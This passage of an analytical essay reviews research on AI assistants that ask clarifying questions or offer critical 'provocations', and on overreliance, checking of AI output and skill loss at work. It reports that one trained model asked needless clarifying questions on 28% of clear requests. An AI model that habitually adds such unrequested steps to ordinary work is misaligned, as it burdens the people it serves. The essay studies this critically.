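Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, creative piece or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the specially trained model. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people took by 10.4%. People took 15.6% less time with it than with the instructed model, so the instruction alone made them about 6% slower than they were with the original. One user complained that the instructed model "asked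 me the same questions over and over". At least for a model this small, training it to ask good questions therefore works much better than just telling it to ask questions.

The time saving is weaker evidence than it looks. Every participant had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so nobody could accept a decent first draft and stop there, as people at work often do. They also rated their own documents, and the underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B, was small even by 2024 standards.

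The trained model also asked too many questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, but also on 28% of clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. If 10 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, the trained model would ask about 5 useful questions and 25 needless ones. If 50 were ambiguous, it would ask about 26 useful questions and 14 needless ones. Teevan believes that nobody gives enough context at first, and if that is true of most requests at work, frequent questions are worth the trouble. People who have learned to write detailed prompts will mostly find them annoying.

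### Testing provocations

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested criticism that people hadn't asked for. They gave 24 people a spreadsheet tool in which AI suggested criteria for making a shortlist. Half chose charities for grants, and half chose bad films for a family movie night. For 12 of the 24, each suggested criterion came with a "provocation", a critique of no more than two sentences. One, for example, was that a detailed grant proposal doesn't guarantee a successful project.

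If provocations make people think for themselves, their shortlists should differ more. On a scale from 0 (completely different lists) to 1 (identical lists), the typical similarity between two people's charity lists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without. For films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without. The differences were sizeable and in the hoped-for direction, but with so few people they weren't statistically significant. Microsoft Research's *Tools for Thought* (2024), a project page that the company still updates, says the provocations resulted in "more varied shortlists" but doesn't mention that the differences weren't statistically significant.

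The two groups took almost the same number of actions in the tool, 155 and 152, and the provocations had no significant effect on overall scores for reflection or trust. The best evidence for the provocations comes from what participants said while working. One realized that new charities might not have had time to build a track record, and others added criteria or changed their importance. Drosos and colleagues looked for examples that occurred only in the group with provocations. They acknowledged their own bias in favour of the idea and discarded many of their initial findings because of it. The remaining examples show that provocations can start useful thinking, but not how often they do so or whether they improve the shortlists.

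People who saw provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong, scoring 3.1 out of 5 on average compared with 4.1 for the others. They also rated the tool higher for providing security. Perhaps they took the criticism beside each suggestion as a sign that someone had already checked it. The finding could be a fluke, since the two reflection questionnaires had 30 questions and one or two significant differences would be likely by chance. But there were three, and all of them counted against provocations.

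### Time and attention

A clarifying question is worth asking if it saves more time than it takes. If answering takes 20 seconds and redoing a bad deck takes five minutes, asking saves time overall when it prevents more than one bad deck per 15 questions. Provocations are harder to justify this way because everyone notices the delay, but few offices measure the benefit, which is better decisions.

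Several small studies summarized by Microsoft Research found that AI that asks users to explain or choose can increase their mental effort. In a simulated investment task with 21 people, one assistant asked them to explain their reasoning before it gave feedback, while another simply made recommendations. The first led to more diversified portfolios but took more mental effort. In another study, with 16 people, the software turned a user's first prompt into a set of relevant options to choose from. This made it easier to supply context but increased mental effort and made the software less predictable.

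The evidence on conversation catalysts is similar. A tool that asked 18 people about the purpose of a meeting beforehand helped them notice overlooked concerns and sometimes led them to cancel the meeting. But when 15 professionals tried software that interrupted meetings as they drifted off topic, they found the pop-ups effective but socially disruptive, and preferred a quiet visual display.

Users may also stop reading the questions. One participant in the shortlist study was so used to "fluff (warning) text" that they expected to ignore any provocation that didn't suggest an action. Others said they would skip provocations when in a hurry, and one with relevant expertise found nothing new in them. Drosos and colleagues recommend making provocations more specific and not styling them as warnings. Sarkar accepts that constant criticism would frustrate people, and *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*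 (2024), a follow-up to his proposal, leaves open when and how provocations should appear. Important decisions in unfamiliar fields seem the best place to start, because participants said they would pay more attention when the stakes were high.

### Who should write the prompt

Teevan's simplest advice is to ask the model for help with the prompt. She told Microsoft's WorkLab that people wrongly think they must know exactly what they want before they begin, and that helping with planning is one of a model's greatest skills. This advice could conflict with her larger argument. If planning is part of the thinking that people should keep practising, having a model do it is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool.

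How much people lose by letting a model write their prompt depends on which part it writes. They lose little by letting it find the words and layout that suit a model, especially as those change with each new version. They lose more by letting it set the goal. If the presenter asks for a good prompt for turning a report into slides, the model may fill in a general business audience and ten slides. She gets a detailed prompt without having decided that the meeting is about money. If the model asked her about the audience instead, that decision would stay with her.

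Ready-made options fall somewhere in between. They remind people of choices they had forgotten, but they also tempt people to pick the nearest option when none fits. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that the effort of writing explicit prompts may itself teach self-awareness and task decomposition, though they think there are friendlier ways to teach both. They also warn that an easy interface can make people feel more competent than they are. A sensible compromise is for the user to write one sentence about the work's purpose before asking the model for anything, then check the model's prompt against it.

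Newer models probably reduce some of these demands and increase others. In her Harvard Business Review article, Teevan predicted that people would have to supply less background as software learned more about them, but that planning would matter more once models could take actions. Agents can now split up a long job and try another approach when one fails, so they take over some of the task decomposition and flexibility. But they can't look up a goal that the user hasn't decided on. Judging the output may also get harder as there is more of it, since one of the psychology experiments behind the framework found that people settle for less certainty when a problem takes longer. The test of CollabLLM can't show whether these changes reduce the demands overall, because its model was too small to do the long jobs that agents do. Clarifying questions should still matter more for agents, because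 a misunderstanding at the start can now waste a day of an agent's work instead of producing one bad deck.

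## Checking AI output, overreliance and lost skills

Teevan thinks a person has to answer for the result of a task, however much of it AI does. She told UNLEASH in 2026 that nobody can hold a model responsible for what it does and that "accountability lives with humans." She wants teams to agree on who is accountable for the outcomes AI produces. She also wants leaders to talk openly about using AI while making clear that they are still responsible for the content. People have a reason to hide their use of AI, because others may think less of work if they know AI helped make it.

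The rule makes sense, since a model can't lose its job or pay damages. But "humans" could mean the person who typed the prompt, the manager who set the deadline or the company that built the model. Teevan leaves the choice to each organization and expects human-resources departments to work out the process. Responsibility will probably fall on the user most of the time, which suits a software company. That is fair only if the user has the time and knowledge to check the work.

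### What checking involves

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected hundreds of examples of how people check AI's work. Hank Lee was at Carnegie Mellon University and his six co-authors were at Microsoft Research. A nurse they surveyed had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for patients newly diagnosed with diabetes, then compared it with her hospital's guidelines. An auditor had ChatGPT summarize her past work for a resume, then took out regulations that didn't apply in her country. A concert director found the pieces AI suggested too American and chose a programme that suited local conditions.

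Of the 319 people in the survey, 125 described checking output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran or a text met the client's requirements, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. Only 30 mentioned working on the prompt, and six mentioned setting a goal. Because the answers were free text, people may have left out things they do without noticing. Still, most of them seem to think judgment starts when the answer arrives, whereas Teevan wants a lot of it to happen earlier.

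After finding a fault, the user still has to get a better answer. Seventy-two people described trouble with this. One programmer asked for a different fix and kept getting the same wrong one. Another worker's colleagues criticized a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, but she couldn't see how she might have improved it. People like her can accept responsibility for the output without being able to do much about its quality.

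Polished writing makes faults harder to find. Tankelevitch and colleagues explain this with "processing fluency", the ease with which a person takes something in. Information that is easy to process seems more accurate, and people who feel confident spend less time thinking it over and change their minds less often. A clumsy sentence makes readers stop, which gives them a chance to notice a wrong number. Chatbots write smoothly whether or not the facts are right, so readers get fewer of these chances.

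Butler and colleagues cite a Microsoft survey of 1,800 full-time employees in which two in three trusted AI agents and 60% skipped accuracy checks. They don't say whether the 60% skipped checks always or only sometimes.

### Confidence in AI and in oneself

Lee and colleagues studied when people think critically about AI output. They recruited people online who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and asked each for three real examples: one of creating something, one of finding or working with information, and one of getting advice. They received 957 examples and kept 936 after removing vague, duplicate and irrelevant ones. Almost everyone used ChatGPT, while only 19% used Copilot inside Microsoft's products. About 72% of participants were under 35.

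The researchers defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that divides thinking into six activities:

- knowledge, or recalling facts and ideas
- comprehension, or understanding and organizing them
- application, or using them to solve a problem
- analysis, or breaking something into parts
- synthesis, or putting ideas together
- evaluation, or judging quality against criteria

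For each example, people said whether they had thought critically and rated how much effort each of the six activities took compared with doing the task without AI. They also rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

People reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with roughly half the odds of critical thinking, the equivalent of a 60% chance becoming about 43%. People were more likely to think critically when they had more confidence in themselves or in evaluating the output. An extra point of self-confidence was equivalent to a 60% chance becoming about 66%, and an extra point of confidence in evaluating the output to it becoming about 67%. The evidence for these two links is weaker, and the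 one for evaluation only just reached statistical significance.

General trust in AI didn't predict whether people thought critically. Akgun and Toker (2026) conclude in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that the effect of confidence depends on what people are confident in. Training may therefore do more by showing staff which of their own tasks AI does badly than by telling them to be wary of AI in general.

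People also reported that AI made thinking easier in 55% to 79% of the examples they rated, depending on the activity. Lee and colleagues describe a change in the kind of effort too, from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting AI's answers into the work, and from doing a task to overseeing it. They call this oversight "stewardship" and prefer that word to "collaborator" because the person remains responsible for the work. They therefore accept Teevan's rule about accountability, but treat it as a reason to avoid her metaphor.

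*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) takes the survey to mean that AI redistributes critical thinking instead of removing it. The effort ratings only partly fit this. If the work had simply moved from producing to checking, evaluation should have become harder. AI saved people the least effort on evaluation, but they still rated it as easier in 55% of examples and harder in only 16%.

### Why the survey can't show that skills declined

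Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone's thinking in their survey, so they couldn't have found that it had got worse. Some news coverage nevertheless presented the survey as evidence that AI causes people's thinking to atrophy. The word "atrophied" appears in the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarize an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. She argued that when machines take over routine work, people lose the practice they need for the unusual cases they still have to handle.

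Easy tasks could explain part of the link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking, because Lee and colleagues allowed for the broad type of task but not for its difficulty. Fifty-five people said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. Suppose an office worker asks ChatGPT to make an email more formal and sends the result after a quick glance. She would report high confidence in the AI, no critical thinking and less effort, yet she might reason as well as she did a year earlier. Less critical thinking could also lead to higher confidence, since people who never check the output won't see the mistakes that would have lowered their confidence.

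To show a decline, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it. Self-reports are a poor substitute. Lee and colleagues noticed that people sometimes confused less effort overall with less effort in critical thinking. They also state that their analysis "does not establish causation", but they invited some confusion about this by writing earlier in the paper that confidence in the tool often diminishes independent problem-solving.

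The survey is better evidence about why people don't check AI output. A sales representative said he had little time to think about the results because he might lose his job if he missed his daily quota. A marketer left checking to another part of her team. Others said they couldn't judge answers on subjects they didn't know. In all these cases, bad output could get through even if nobody had lost any skill.

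Teevan's view of the survey is hard to establish. She doesn't mention it in the *Ideas* podcast, and it doesn't come up in UNLEASH's account of its interview with her. *AI and the Future of Work* (2025), Section's announcement of her conversation with Scott Galloway that June, listed the question of how people can "avoid cognitively atrophying" when they no longer do the work themselves, but the wording is Section's and the announcement doesn't mention the survey. The pages on thinking and learning in the New Future of Work report don't cite the survey either, which is surprising because three of the survey's authors also worked on the report. Microsoft did present the survey to the public in *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work*, a post about its research on thinking.

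### From doing to choosing

In the report Teevan co-edits, Butler and colleagues describe a shift from "thinking by doing" to "choosing from outputs", which may reduce the judgment people need to develop and keep their expertise. An analyst who writes her own market summary has to decide which figures matter, and she finds out where her argument fails when she can't finish a paragraph. If she picks the best of three AI summaries, she can skip most of this. After a year she may know less about how summaries go wrong and so be worse at picking one.

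This could become a vicious circle, since the less able she is to check AI's work, the more she has to trust it. But choosing is also practice, and editors develop good judgment partly by reading other people's drafts. Butler and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of offloading in each situation rather than handing over everything they can.

The report's most direct evidence of a lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues found that after three months of using AI to help spot polyps during colonoscopies, doctors became significantly worse at finding precancerous growths without it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same period, and finding polyps on a screen is different from writing a report. But the study measured how well people did without AI, which the survey of office workers didn't.

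Two laboratory studies in the report found effects that lasted after people stopped using AI. Kumar and colleagues asked people to generate ideas with and without a language model. The model improved results while people had it, but mostly because they handed the work over to it. People who had seen the model's strategies or guidance did worse in later rounds without help, and their ideas remained less varied. Bangerl and colleagues found that AI didn't change how many ideas groups produced, but groups developed their ideas less, even when they later worked without it.

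Someone who has just read ten AI suggestions may struggle to think of anything else for a while but be fine the next day, so it would be a stretch to call this a lost skill. Butler and colleagues also cite a review that found few long-term or workplace studies of AI and creativity. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which came out of a workshop of researchers in this field, treats which uses of AI affect critical thinking as an open question.

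The point at which people turn to AI seems to matter. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who used a language model before thinking for themselves had fewer original ideas and felt less creative than people who used it afterwards. Rebecca Janssen raised the same question of timing in *Ideas*. In their April 2026 post, Teevan and nine colleagues suggest that learners try problems before turning to AI. This advice is easy to follow, and it gives people something of their own to compare with the AI's answer.

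Research on students also suggests that the effects of AI depend on how people use it. According to Butler and colleagues, learning may be shallower when AI supplies summaries and syntheses, and students can overestimate their own skills. But in one trial they cite, students learned more, and faster, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. So using AI doesn't have to mean learning less, but it matters which part of the work the student still does.

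### Friction and the liberal arts

When The Wall Street Journal asked AI executives in 2026 what they tell their own children about future jobs, Teevan said that developing critical thinking "requires friction, doing things that are hard, doing deep thinking". She added that a traditional liberal-arts education is "really important" for this. *Liberal arts degrees have long paid the worst salaries* (Fore, 2026), a Fortune article, quoted her remarks and noted that she has four sons aged 17 to 21. According to the essay *Raising Kids in the Age of AI*, she is also a trustee of Yale, so she has a tie to this kind of education.

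The claim about friction has decent support. Education researchers use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow students down but help them learn, and the April post makes the same point. But the difficulty has to exercise the right skill. Students learn much more from working out why two historians disagree than from the tedious work of formatting 40 footnotes by hand.

The case for the liberal arts in particular is weaker. Engineering and mathematics are also hard and also teach people to find mistakes. A liberal-arts degree relies heavily on reading and essays, and language models can summarize the reading and write the essays, so a student can now avoid much of the friction Teevan values. The degree will help only if the college gets students to do the thinking themselves. Fore's employment figures also give the case little support. He points to 7.8% unemployment among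 computer engineering graduates as a sign of trouble in technical fields, but the only major with a higher rate was anthropology, which he counts among the liberal arts.

General critical thinking also catches only some AI errors. A philosophy graduate may notice that an argument doesn't follow, but she won't notice a wrong drug dose unless she knows something about medicine. One person in Lee and colleagues' survey said it is hard to tell whether an answer, such as a translation or the solution to a maths problem, is right without knowing the topic. If junior hiring keeps falling, fewer people will pick up this knowledge at work, and a broad education can't fully replace it.

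### Which losses matter

Teevan sounds much more relaxed about losing the ability to read maps. On Microsoft's WorkLab podcast, she attributed her children's inability to read them to turn-by-turn directions, then described the new uses that digital maps had made possible. She presented the change as progress and didn't suggest teaching her children to read maps, though she never said the loss was acceptable.

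MediaPost quotes Liz Reid, Google's head of search, as saying of digital maps, "We lost some skill, but as a result, we've unlocked new things." She thinks people can no longer find their way around a town from memory but are freer to explore.

Teevan hasn't explained why losing map-reading should worry us less than losing critical thinking. One reason that fits her other views is that people need critical thinking to check AI, whereas drivers don't usually need to read a map to tell whether directions worked, because they can see whether they have arrived. By this reasoning, people can safely give up a skill if they will notice the tool's mistakes without it and the mistakes are easy to fix. Many office skills meet both conditions, such as remembering which Excel menu makes a pivot table.

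By the same test, even map-reading matters in the Arctic, where getting lost can kill you, whereas a wrong turn in a city only wastes a few minutes. Losing many professional skills can also have serious consequences. A lawyer who can no longer research a point of law may not discover that an AI-written brief cites an invented case until a judge does, and the lawyer will be accountable for it.

The test is also hard to apply in advance, because many skills are useful both for doing a job and for checking it. For example, someone could hand drafting to AI as routine work and later find that drafting was how they noticed gaps in their own argument.

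### Whether a company that sells ease can supply friction

Software can make people think more. In a study that Lee and colleagues describe, measures such as making people wait for the AI's answer reduced overreliance more than explaining the answer did. Microsoft researchers have also tested provocations for this purpose. But people may not want such features. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred automated help because it was easier, even though it did less for their thinking. Making the features optional may not solve this. Jake Hofman said in *Ideas* that most students use ordinary chatbots, and not necessarily in a mode meant for learning.

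Hofman also compared AI today to the early days of social media, when companies optimized for adoption and engagement and caused side effects that are still hard to untangle. He said developers are under so much pressure to release products that they will probably give little attention to wider effects on users unless leaders ask them to. Teevan, one of those leaders, agreed and talked about the need for AI literacy that isn't focused on the short term, but she didn't say what Microsoft would change in Copilot.

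Microsoft does have a commercial reason to add some friction. Its business customers pay for the mistakes their staff miss, so they might welcome a feature that makes someone confirm the figures in a contract before sending it. Friction that builds skill will be harder to sell, because the delay costs the employer money today, while much of the benefit comes years later and may go to the worker's next employer.

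Some features could avoid this conflict. Butler and colleagues cite a study in which the AI explained how its choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. People became better at making decisions on their own and were no less accurate with the AI. If more features like this work, Microsoft could protect some skills without making Copilot much slower. For other skills, people will probably depend on schools and on employers willing to let new staff write a bad first draft before opening Copilot.
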